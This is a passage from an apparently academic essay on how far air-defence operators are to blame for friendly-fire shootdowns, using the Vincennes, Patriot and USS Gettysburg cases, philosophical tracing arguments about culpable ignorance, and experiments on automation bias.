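On the capacitarian test, Rogers has a strong excuse for not knowing that the aircraft was climbing. The system had this information, but his large screens didn't show it, and an experienced officer he had good reason to trust was telling him the opposite. His excuse for believing that the aircraft was an F-14 is a little weaker, because someone had suggested a commercial flight about three minutes before he fired and he only raised a hand in response. The adviser had about 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, which is long enough to look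 at a read-out. But he was also relaying the surface and air battles to headquarters by radio, a duty the inquiry recommended removing from his post. Crist's criticism of his lapse seems fair, though the Navy had given him too much to do.

### Operators' influence on the design

Ding thinks such inquiries start too late in the sequence of events. The official report on the Vincennes refers to Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which won the main Aegis contract in 1969.

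In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast a track's altitude was changing. He recalls screaming at his boss about it, but he lost the argument. The project followed a waterfall model, in which requirements, design, building and testing come one after another. Jaffe says that RCA wrote the software requirements and sent them to the Navy, and the Navy responded with one meeting of a few hours. By the time sailors could try the system, changing its basic design was too expensive.

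Testing didn't make up for this. Government auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could roughly predict what a test threat would be, when it would come, and from where. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, says of one early Patriot interface that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army issued it to soldiers anyway because it had already spent the money.

Jaffe's story is one man's memory of an old quarrel, but Crowe's recommendation supports it. Within weeks of the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into a display of "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Rogers could have read the fact he lacked from such a display in about a second. The display would not have corrected the F-14 tag, and Ding accepts that human error played a part. So the argument supports an excuse for the altitude mistake, but not for everything a crew does with a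 badly designed screen.

### Explanations within seconds

Aegis labels tracks with if-then rules, so in principle a display could list the rules that a track had met. A machine-learned label is harder to explain because it comes from a model fitted to many examples, and there may be no short list of rules to show. Designers can add software that explains the label, for instance by marking the features of the track that most influenced it. This would let operators see the basis for a label, if they have time to read the explanation.

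In the 40-second case, an operator who sends the IFF query has 12 seconds to spare, so an explanation that takes 15 seconds to read would push out the query. That is a bad trade, because a query brings in new evidence about the aircraft, while an explanation only describes how the system used evidence it already had. If the explanation takes three seconds ("based on speed and course, no IFF reply"), the operator can read it and still send the query, and it points her to the check she needs. With a 20-second window even three seconds is one too many. (These reading times are invented. Real ones would have to come from trials with trained crews and a running countdown.)

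The crew of the Vincennes already had many reasons to think the aircraft was hostile, and Rogers later listed 16 indicators he had in mind. A fluent explanation of a wrong label could have given them one more. It might have helped to show them a short notice of the contrary evidence, which was that the aircraft was climbing and its track showed no Mode II reply. For decisions made in seconds, flagging a conflict in the data seems more promising than justifying the label.

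Explanations also affect who gets the blame. An operator who reads that a label is based only on speed, and has time to check it, can't claim she didn't know how weak the evidence was. If she doesn't have time to read the explanation, she learns nothing from it, but an investigator who later finds it in the records may still conclude that she had the information in front of her.

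## When an operator is at fault for not knowing

Suppose the operator in the 40-second case sends the IFF query and gets no reply. She takes the silence as a sign that the track is hostile, and consents. Her IFF equipment has been failing all week, but she doesn't know that because she missed the briefing about it. She used the 40 seconds well, given what she knew. If she is to blame for the pilot's death, it must be because of something she did earlier.

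### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is at fault for not knowing something. They usually establish the fault with a tracing argument, which bases blame for a later act on an earlier choice that led to it. (The "tracing condition" in one theory of meaningful human control is a different idea.) For example, a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may by then be too drunk to control the car, but was sober when they started drinking.

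A tracing argument against the operator has five steps:

1. She had a duty to find something out, such as the state of her equipment.
2. She neglected that duty at a time when she had enough control to fulfil it.
3. She could reasonably have foreseen that the neglect might lead to this kind of harm.
4. The neglect caused her later ignorance.
5. Her ignorance led her to approve the wrongful shot.

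Step 4 is easy to overlook. If the briefing never mentioned the IFF fault, she would not have learned of it by attending. She still deserves criticism for missing the briefing, but this argument no longer connects her absence to the death.

Even when all five steps hold, the operator is probably less to blame than someone who fired knowing the aircraft was friendly. Fernando Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, finds it plausible that culpable ignorance still excuses to some degree, because it is always worse to do wrong knowingly.

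### Knowing neglect and unexercised capacities

Step 2 leaves open whether the operator had to realise that she was neglecting a duty. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think she did. Rosen's example is a surgeon who orders type B blood for a type A patient because she didn't double-check the chart. She is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for not knowing the blood type. She can't directly control what she knows, so any blame must come from her failure to check. But if the check slipped her mind, she also didn't know that she was failing to check, and the same question arises about that ignorance. Perhaps she is forgetful and should have asked a colleague to remind her, but that may have slipped her mind too.

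The regress stops only where the operator knowingly neglected a duty. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act", meaning an act against the person's own best judgment. Rosen thinks we are rarely justified in blaming anyone, because people seldom do wrong in this way and it is hard to tell when they have.

Rudy accepts that blame for acting in ignorance requires blame for the ignorance, but he denies that ignorance is always beyond a person's direct control. He argues that this view follows from defining control as acting intentionally and in full awareness of the moral stakes. Nobody remembers or notices things intentionally, so by this definition nobody has direct control over either. Rudy is a capacitarian, so he ties control to a person's capacities instead. If the surgeon could and should have remembered to check the chart, she can be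 blamed for forgetting. It is no excuse that checking never crossed her mind, although extreme fatigue might be one.

He admits that he has no conclusive argument against Rosen. His case is for people who want a theory that preserves most ordinary blame, so it won't persuade anyone who suspects that ordinary blame is often unfair. The example of weapon crews gives another reason to side with him. Suppose one operator wonders whether to ask about the IFF equipment and decides not to bother, while the question never occurs to her colleague. On Rosen's view, only the first can be to blame, so the colleague escapes blame by caring less about the job.

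Rudy's view carries a different risk, which is that after an accident an investigator can too easily say that a trained operator "could have" remembered almost anything. The investigator should look for evidence of that capacity, such as whether the operator asked about equipment faults on other watches, and check whether anything on this watch should have prompted her.

### Harm that was hard to foresee

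In 2005, Manuel Vargas objected to tracing arguments on the grounds that people often can't foresee the later harm when they make the earlier choice. Timpe discusses two of his cases in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*. Jeff is a middle manager who lays off employees rudely because he is a jerk. He made himself one at 15, to attract girls, and couldn't reasonably have foreseen then that he would one day humiliate people who were losing their jobs. Paulina freezes in fear as an alligator attacks her small son. She had long known that she was afraid of such animals and could have had therapy, but when she last considered it she had no plans for children. Both seem responsible at first, but neither made an earlier free choice while foreseeing what happened.

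John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Vargas describes the outcome too narrowly. Jeff couldn't foresee those particular layoffs, but he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and blame may require no more foresight than that. Timpe thinks that giving up tracing would be too drastic, because it would then be hard to explain why the drunk driver is to blame. He argues that thinking more about the knowledge condition makes the problem much smaller than Vargas claims. He agrees with Vargas that the hard cases are those in which people act from habit or character. A student who doesn't know the answers in a test because he went to a party instead of studying is not a hard case.

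The reply from Fischer and Tognazzini works for weapon crews if the foreseeable harm isn't described too broadly. An operator who skips a class on IFF faults can foresee misidentifying an aircraft, even if she can't foresee which one. If foreseeing that "something might go wrong" were enough, any lapse would make her liable to blame for every later accident. A sensible middle course is to ask whether the neglected duty was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Instructors teach IFF faults so that crews don't shoot down friends, so this death qualifies, but it wouldn't if she had skipped a class on packing equipment for transport.

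### Training, handovers and repairs

Skipped training best fits a tracing argument, because the operator resembles the student who went to the party. If she stayed in bed knowing that the class covered IFF faults, and saw what her ignorance might lead to, even Rosen can blame her. If she forgot the class, she is blameworthy only on a view like Rudy's. If her commander sent her to other work that morning, the decision to miss the class was the commander's.

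An operator whose training never covered a failure did not choose to remain ignorant of it, and she can hardly ask about a fault she has never heard of. We should then look to the people who designed the training. In March 2003, a Patriot battery guarding an air base in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both crew members. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports that a British inquiry criticised the battery's unrealistic training, gaps in certification and lack of communications equipment. A Patriot platoon leader complained that, with so much going on in the practice battles, "all it trains you to do is just react". Soldiers trained this way may fail to pause when a pause would have saved a life, but they did not choose their training.

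Both operators are responsible for making a watch handover complete. The outgoing operator should pass on what she knows, and the incoming one should ask. If the incoming operator asks about the equipment and is told that it is fine, she has met her duty. If the outgoing operator doesn't mention the equipment and the incoming one doesn't ask, both may be at fault.

A single sentence about a fault can change what an operator should infer from the same screen. Suppose that an unidentified track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly aircraft, and that missiles never reply to IFF.

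| State of the IFF equipment | Friendly aircraft that show no reply | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 1 / 1.02 = 98% |
| Faulty | 50% | 1 / 1.5 = 67% |

An operator who thinks the equipment works will be almost certain that a silent track is a missile. If she knows about the fault, she has a strong reason to make another check if she has time, because firing would carry a one-in-three chance of killing friendly forces.

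When a known fault goes unrepaired, someone knows about it even if the operator doesn't. Before the Dhahran attack in 1991, the Patriot Project Office told users part of what it knew about the system's timing error. According to a 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office, it sent them a message four days before the attack, warning that very long run times could disturb the system's tracking and that a software change was coming. The message didn't say how long was too long. A crew that received it had some reason to ask, but most of the responsibility still lies with the people who sent so vague a warning. An operator who does know about a fault can't plead ignorance of it, so her blame depends on whether she reported it and allowed for it. This can be hard, because a crew that resets the same equipment every few hours may come to see the resets as routine.

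In all these cases an investigator can start from the missing fact, find the last person who had it or should have obtained it, and ask why it went no further. Several people may be at fault.

### The night of the Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, Red Sea time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and narrowly missed another. Both crews survived. The Gettysburg commanded air and missile defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. As Marine Corps Times and others describe it, the investigation records nearly every kind of failure that a tracing argument might lead back to.

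The ship's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who worked from the redacted report, writes that the watch officer's logbook showed an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown, when there should have been none. In the final five hours before it, the crew reset the IFF five times without telling the strike group, although standing orders required every ship to have a fully working system. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities, was also dropping out.

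The cruiser and the carrier also had little practice together. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. One strike-group official told investigators that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration". Aircrew couldn't recall anyone from the Gettysburg's air-defence staff attending the rehearsal for that day's strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but these left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships should hand targets over to each other.

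Shukla's chronology gives these times:

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft have released their weapons and start home; a radar plane tracks eight more incoming threats, and commanders reassign some of the returning jets to defence and refuelling |
| 21:09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile |
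| 21:51 | The strike aircraft are back aboard; some defending fighters, tankers and the radar plane are still up |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | The ship announces that it is engaging and fires its first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | The ship fires its second missile |

(Marine Corps Times puts both launches about a minute later.) Link 16 came back just after 21:00, but observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The captain, Justin Hodges, had been surprised when jets from the strike were switched to defence, and had called his superiors with concerns. Shortly before the engagement, the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The radar plane was having trouble with its radar.

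The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had also just taken over in the ship's control room and didn't know about the IFF malfunction. The returning jets appeared on screen as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

The first jet was a tanker, flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots on its way to land. Its crew saw the missile launch and assumed the target was a Houthi weapon, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The second jet, five nautical miles behind, accelerated, and the missile fired at it passed one or two plane lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third friendly jet but didn't fire at it.

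At 23:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on a track that the system had shown as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. Since the second missile left about 40 seconds after the first, most of that delay came too late to affect either shot, but it did matter for the third jet and anyone else in the air.

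### Who was at fault for not knowing

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported that investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". (TWZ has "responsible", but three other outlets have "reasonable".) The investigators judged the decision wrong given all the information available to him, and added that he had little grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it.

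They also considered what happened before the shot. In a passage quoted by TWZ, they list the faulty IFF and data links and the crew's poor proficiency, then describe the captain as "possessing the ability to have understood and mitigated both". This is a tracing argument, and it is closer to Rudy's view than to Rosen's because it relies on what the captain was able to understand and does not require that he knowingly neglected a duty. It requires only modest foresight, since the IFF was failing eleven times a day and anyone who knew of the failures could foresee that a friendly aircraft might appear unidentified.

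The investigators acknowledged that some causes of the captain's ignorance were outside his control. He didn't decide how often his ship trained with the carrier. His call about the reassigned jets counts partly in his favor, because he raised a concern as he should have, but it also shows he had reason to think his information about who was still flying might be out of date.

The new watch has a better excuse for not knowing about the IFF fault. The logbook and the previous watch both had the information, so blame for the gap depends on what the outgoing operators said and what the incoming ones asked. The public accounts don't settle that. They do suggest that the fault isn't a complete excuse, because the investigators thought other data should have identified the jets as friendly. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*,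 they found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but didn't speak up forcefully enough. (They also found that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology.)

Responsibility can also be traced to people off the ship. The strike group worked under "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless a superior stops them, so its admiral was in much the same position as an operator in veto mode. The investigators concluded that he should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted to an earlier failure when he approved the investigation. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, he wrote, considering its equipment and proficiency. He was in a better position than any operator to see both problems together and to demand repairs or more training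 before the fighting started, so his admission should be treated as more than a courtesy.

The Navy later found that the problem between Aegis and the IFF equipment affected ships across the fleet, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which appeared before the investigation came out, the retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer claims that the Gettysburg received its software with serious faults that nobody told the ship about. He also says that one operator had earlier received a friendly IFF reply from the jet, and that another identified it by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, so the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer relies on unnamed sources, and the published findings don't confirm these details. If he is right, whoever withheld the list of faults shares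 the blame for the crew not knowing the cause. But the crew could see that the IFF kept failing, and didn't need to know the cause to report that.

### Whether the Navy removed the captain

Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025. Navy officials described the change as regular and on schedule in Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025). Hodges had taken command in February 2023, and The Washington Times calls two years a standard tour. Marine Corps Times and TWZ both write that he was "relieved", which sounds like a dismissal, but the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the word only to mean that one captain took over from another.

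By contrast, the Navy publicly dismissed the captain of the Truman after a collision in February 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives "a loss of confidence in his ability to command" as the reason. So the evidence suggests that Hodges's tour ended normally. He may still have been punished, because the Navy says it took "accountability actions" over the shootdown but won't say against whom.

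### Looking beyond the final moment in law

American courts have faced a similar question about how far back to look when judging a police officer's use of force. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill and shot Barnes dead. About two seconds passed between the jump and the first shot. The lower courts considered only whether Felix was in danger at the moment he fired. They ruled for him because he was clinging to a moving car.

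In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach. It held that courts must consider all the circumstances, including what happened before the final seconds. Earlier events can help either side, because they may show why a reasonable officer would have seen an ambiguous movement as a threat or as harmless.

The Court left open whether an officer's role in creating the danger, for instance by jumping onto the car, counts against him. The ruling therefore supports considering earlier events when judging whether a shot was reasonable, but it doesn't endorse a tracing argument, in which the person's earlier conduct is itself the wrong.

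If the captain of a ship like the Gettysburg knows that the IFF has failed all week, a track's failure to respond is weaker evidence that it is a missile, so firing is less reasonable. That history doesn't make firing less reasonable for an operator who has just come on watch and has never heard of the fault. To blame her for not knowing, an investigator would have to show that she should have asked.

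## Whether trusting the system excuses or aggravates

Suppose the operator in the 40-second case has working equipment and attended every briefing. She reads the missile label, skips the IFF query and consents after 18 seconds. When asked why, she says the system is nearly always right. She seems to have an excuse, because she had a reason to believe the label, but she also seems to be admitting fault, because her job was to catch the system's mistakes.

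### Bias, complacency and justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. An operator with this bias might consent to an attack even though her screen shows a friendly IFF reply, because she trusts the system's "hostile" label. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The bias can also cause errors of omission, in which she ignores a real missile because the system raised no alert.

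Complacency is a failure to monitor the system. An operator who is busy with the radio and a log may not notice that the IFF read-out has been blank for an hour. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They think that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

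Relying on the system is justified when the operator has good evidence that it is right and no better evidence is available. An operator who sensibly follows every label will still be wrong once in a hundred times if 99% of the labels are right. Distrust can be worse, as it was in Douer and Meyer's experiments for inspectors who overruled a system more accurate than they were.

A good record justifies less trust than people might think. A system that mislabels 3% of tracks still has about a one in 20 chance of getting 100 in a row right. The record also has to come from conditions similar to those the operator now faces. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the congressional hearing covered by Military Times that statistical AI systems can produce substantially different outputs when their inputs change slightly. Months of correct labels over open sea are therefore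 weak evidence that such a system will label tracks correctly near a crowded coast.

### What a missile label is worth

Suppose a system labels 99% of missiles as missiles, and also labels 1% of friendly aircraft as missiles. It is tempting to conclude that a missile label is right 99% of the time. Whether it is depends on the base rate, which here means the share of all tracks that really are missiles. If *b* is the base rate, the chance that a missile label is right is:

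0.99*b* / (0.99*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to 10,000 tracks.

| Share of tracks that are missiles | Missiles labelled as missiles | Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles | Chance that a missile label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 2% | 198 | 98 | 67% |
| 0.02% | 2 | 100 | 2% |

The last row is roughly the ratio that Patriot crews faced early in the 2003 war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a Pentagon task force that called it a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". The 1% error rate is invented, and many of the coalition's aircraft may never have crossed a Patriot radar, so the 2% isn't an estimate of how Patriot performed. But at that ratio, even if a system mislabelled only one friendly aircraft in 10,000, nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong.

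When 2% of tracks are missiles, one missile label in three is false, but an operator can't easily learn this by watching the system work. It labels 9,900 of the 10,000 tracks correctly, nearly all of them friendly aircraft, so she sees a machine that is right 99% of the time and has no reason to suspect that its missile labels are less reliable.

### Blame when nobody gave the base rate

It would be unfair to blame an operator for not doing this calculation if nobody told her the base rate, since she couldn't have worked it out from a label. But she may still have known roughly what was in the sky. If she had watched friendly jets come home all evening and nobody had fired a missile for a week, she had some reason to doubt a sudden missile label.

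The operator's ignorance of the base rate matters only if knowing it would have changed what she ought to do. In the earlier calculation of expected deaths, firing saved more lives on average if the chance of a missile was above 11% when the object might otherwise be a two-person jet, and above 95% when it might otherwise be an airliner.

| Chance that the label is right | Might be a two-person friendly jet | Might be an airliner |
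|---|---|---|
| 99% | Fire | Fire |
| 67% | Fire | Hold fire |
| 2% | Hold fire | Hold fire |

If the operator has no time to check and the object must be either a missile or a friendly jet, learning that the "missile" label is 67% reliable wouldn't make it wrong to fire, and she would have made the same choice. If the object might be an airliner, knowing the label's reliability would have changed her decision, so her ignorance counts in her favour unless she should have asked how reliable the label was.

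When she has 40 seconds, her blame depends much less on the base rate, because she knows that labels are sometimes wrong and has time for the IFF query. Suppose, as before, that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply when the equipment works, and that missiles never reply. Of the 98 friendly aircraft with a missile label, about two stay silent, along with all 198 missiles. A silent track with a missile label is therefore a missile 99% of the time, up from 67% before the query. (This assumes that the system didn't already use the IFF reply to choose the label.) She can fairly be blamed for skipping the query, even if she can't fairly be blamed for thinking that the label was 99% reliable.

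The people who knew the base rate and told the crew only that the system was "99% accurate" can be criticized for a different reason, because they had time to do the calculation and still gave the crew a figure that was bound to mislead.

### Experiments with aircraft identification

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, practised five times, and then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still being tested.

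Participants changed 23% of their answers. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

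Changing an answer wasn't necessarily an error, since the advice was often right. In practice, participants got 53% of the aircraft right, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had a decent reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study, of similar age, who had also attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check every feature of the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of the rounds where the AI was wrong, and the public in 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser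 was well tested, as people should if their trust depends on evidence.

These rates probably understate the danger to someone who starts out right. The number of rounds analyzed suggests that they include some where the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, and so had no correct answer to change. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, because people who were right from the start may have been counted as rejecting it.

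It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI as reasons but didn't test this. The cadets answered three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for that score, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

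### Experiments with harder evidence

People followed bad advice much more often when they had little other information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images, one at a time for 0.65 seconds each. Each image was marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed at random. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right.

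| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants could think for as long as they liked, so time pressure can't explain the reversals. A lack of confidence probably explains some of them. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In the second experiment, participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were. They had no track record to base that on, so their reliance wasn't justified, but they also couldn't recheck the image.

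Experts can accept an automated system's wrong suggestion even with the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

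Other studies of military tasks found more caution. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, participants relied on automatic cues to a reasonable degree, although the cues didn't make alert participants more accurate. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, no one advised by a robot described following it blindly, and one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people may distrust a computer's ethics and still believe its radar labels, and those who defer without thinking may not notice themselves doing it.

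### From the laboratory to the control room

These experiments don't show how often real crews would err, because the advisers in the aircraft and drone tasks were wrong about half the time, whereas a weapon that crews trust may be wrong very rarely. That reliability probably makes crews more vulnerable to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

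On the other hand, crews know their equipment and can talk to each other. A colleague may spot a false label, but may also repeat it with more confidence, and Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. The participants were also deciding whether to go through with a simulated drone strike, with no missile coming at them, whereas an air-defence operator who holds fire may lose the ship.

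The aircraft task can't measure complacency. The adviser gave advice in every round where participants could revise their answer, so the task never tested whether the adviser's silence would lead them to miss a problem. An operator's attention may also drift over weeks of quiet watches, which a 12-minute survey can't reproduce.

### The case for excuse

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects both novices and experts, that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that simple practice does not cure complacency. If so, an operator who trusts a false label may have done what most competent people would do in her place. John Hawley, who helped the Army study Patriot's accidents, wrote in a 2017 report quoted by Brookings that "humans are very poor" at the monitoring and intervention this kind of job demands. It seems unfair to assign someone a task that people generally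 do badly and then blame her for failing at it.

A common failing can still be blameworthy, though, as when drivers look at their phones. How common a failing is matters only as evidence of how hard it is to avoid, and here the evidence is mixed. People can resist bad advice, especially when they have something reliable to check it against. In Holbrook's second experiment, participants kept about a third of their reversible decisions after the robot disagreed, and the cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer when they could check the aircraft against a guide.

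Training may reduce a bias without preventing it, so the cadets' results are consistent with the review. But they make it harder to argue that a trained operator had no chance of resisting the bias.

A general tendency toward automation bias doesn't explain a particular shot either. An operator who skipped the query because she was bored looks exactly like one who skipped it because she trusted the label. To use automation bias as an excuse, an operator needs some evidence that it affected her decision, such as a remark she made at the time or a habit of querying doubtful tracks when the system hadn't labeled them.

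### The case for aggravation

An operator in approval mode is there to check the system's proposals, so if she simply trusts its label, she has failed at the one task that justified having her there. If she approves every proposal without looking, the weapon is in effect automatic, with an 18-second delay. A designer may have accepted a 1% error rate because he was relying on her to catch the errors, and the pilot relies on the same check when flying home.

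Those who think trusting the system aggravates blame can add that the risk is well known. Someone who knows that long drives make her sleepy should plan a break, and it is no defence that everyone gets sleepy. An operator who knows that labels are persuasive could likewise make a habit of sending the query before she considers the label. Instructions to "stay alert" may not work, but a fixed routine doesn't rely on her noticing her own bias.

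This argument assumes that the operator knew about automation bias. Researchers have documented it for decades, but a junior operator may never have heard of it. Her superiors and the weapon's designers are more likely to have heard of it, and they can also build the query into the procedure. As it becomes more widely known that people are poor at monitoring machines, more of the blame shifts to those who relied on operators to do it well.

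Trust by itself also seems a poor reason for extra blame. An operator who skipped the query because the system had a good record made the same mistake as one who skipped it because she didn't care who was in the aircraft, but had a better reason. Her trust makes her more blameworthy only if she kept it after learning that she shouldn't have. The Navy's finding that the Gettysburg's crew relied too heavily on its technology counts more heavily against anyone aboard who knew how often the IFF was failing.

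Distrusting the system isn't safe either. Kahn and colleagues describe the Vincennes shootdown as people rejecting a correct output from the Aegis system. That isn't quite fair to the captain, whose large screens didn't show the aircraft's altitude, but a crew that had checked the system's data might have held fire. Operators have a duty to compare the system's label with other evidence, which will sometimes show that the system was right.

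### A conflicting cue, time and training

Whether trust excuses an operator depends mostly on whether any evidence conflicted with the label, whether she had time to use that evidence, and whether her training had prepared her to recognise it. The table applies these three questions to versions of the invented case.

| Situation | Does trusting the label excuse her? |
|---|---|
| Every source she could check agrees with the false label | Yes |
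| An IFF query would reveal the mistake, but she has only 20 seconds | Yes, if firing was reasonable given the stakes |
| She has 40 seconds, but no drill ever included a false label | Partly |
| She has 40 seconds, and drills taught her to query missile labels | Hardly at all |
| The same, and she had heard that day about false missile labels | No; ignoring the warning makes it worse |

Training matters less for some cues than for others. Any operator knows what a friendly IFF reply means, so one who sees it and still consents to firing can hardly blame her training. She has a better excuse if the cue was a track that slowed slightly more than a missile would, and no instructor had ever shown her such a track.

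The radiologists are a problem for this test. They had the conflicting evidence in front of them and years of training in reading it, yet even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. If the test allowed no excuse whenever all three facts counted against the person, it would condemn most of these experts. It makes sense for the three facts to rule out a full excuse but allow milder blame when the cue required a fine judgment, as a mammogram does. A friendly reply on a screen is much easier to read, and the cadets' results suggest that trained people usually keep relying on evidence that plain.

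Whether an operator is to blame for complacency also depends on where her attention was. If she missed a cue because her commander had given her the radio and two other consoles as well, she was attending to what she had been asked to do. If she was reading a magazine, the research on competing tasks doesn't excuse her.

In 2003, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing, and the resulting shootdown killed the pilot. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted by Brookings, the operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That is close to a textbook description of automation bias, but it establishes only that he didn't check. To blame him for the death, an investigator would also have to show that his console gave some indication that the target was an aircraft,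 that he had time to see it, and that an operator trained to trust the software could have been expected to look.

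## Doctrine and orders that require deference to the system

An operator who skips the IFF query may be able to say that her orders told her to go by the system's label, which is a better defense than saying that the system is nearly always right. Armed forces write rules about when crews should trust their systems, and those rules can leave an operator very little to decide by the time a track appears.

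### Settling the decision in advance

Choosing the firing mode is the clearest way to make a decision early. A commander who puts a battery in an automatic mode has decided that it will fire at whatever meets the system's criteria unless someone intervenes.

Other orders determine what operators should do when they are in doubt. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists weapon control orders and self-defence criteria among the rules that govern Patriot and Aegis. In American practice a weapon control order puts a unit in one of three states.

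| Order | What the crew may fire at | An unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has identified as hostile | The crew holds fire |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew holds fire unless the aircraft attacks |

Under "weapons tight", an operator's room for judgment depends almost entirely on what counts as identifying a track as hostile. If the only engagement criteria are speed, height and course, a computer can apply them by itself, and an operator who thinks the track looks odd has no criterion to cite.

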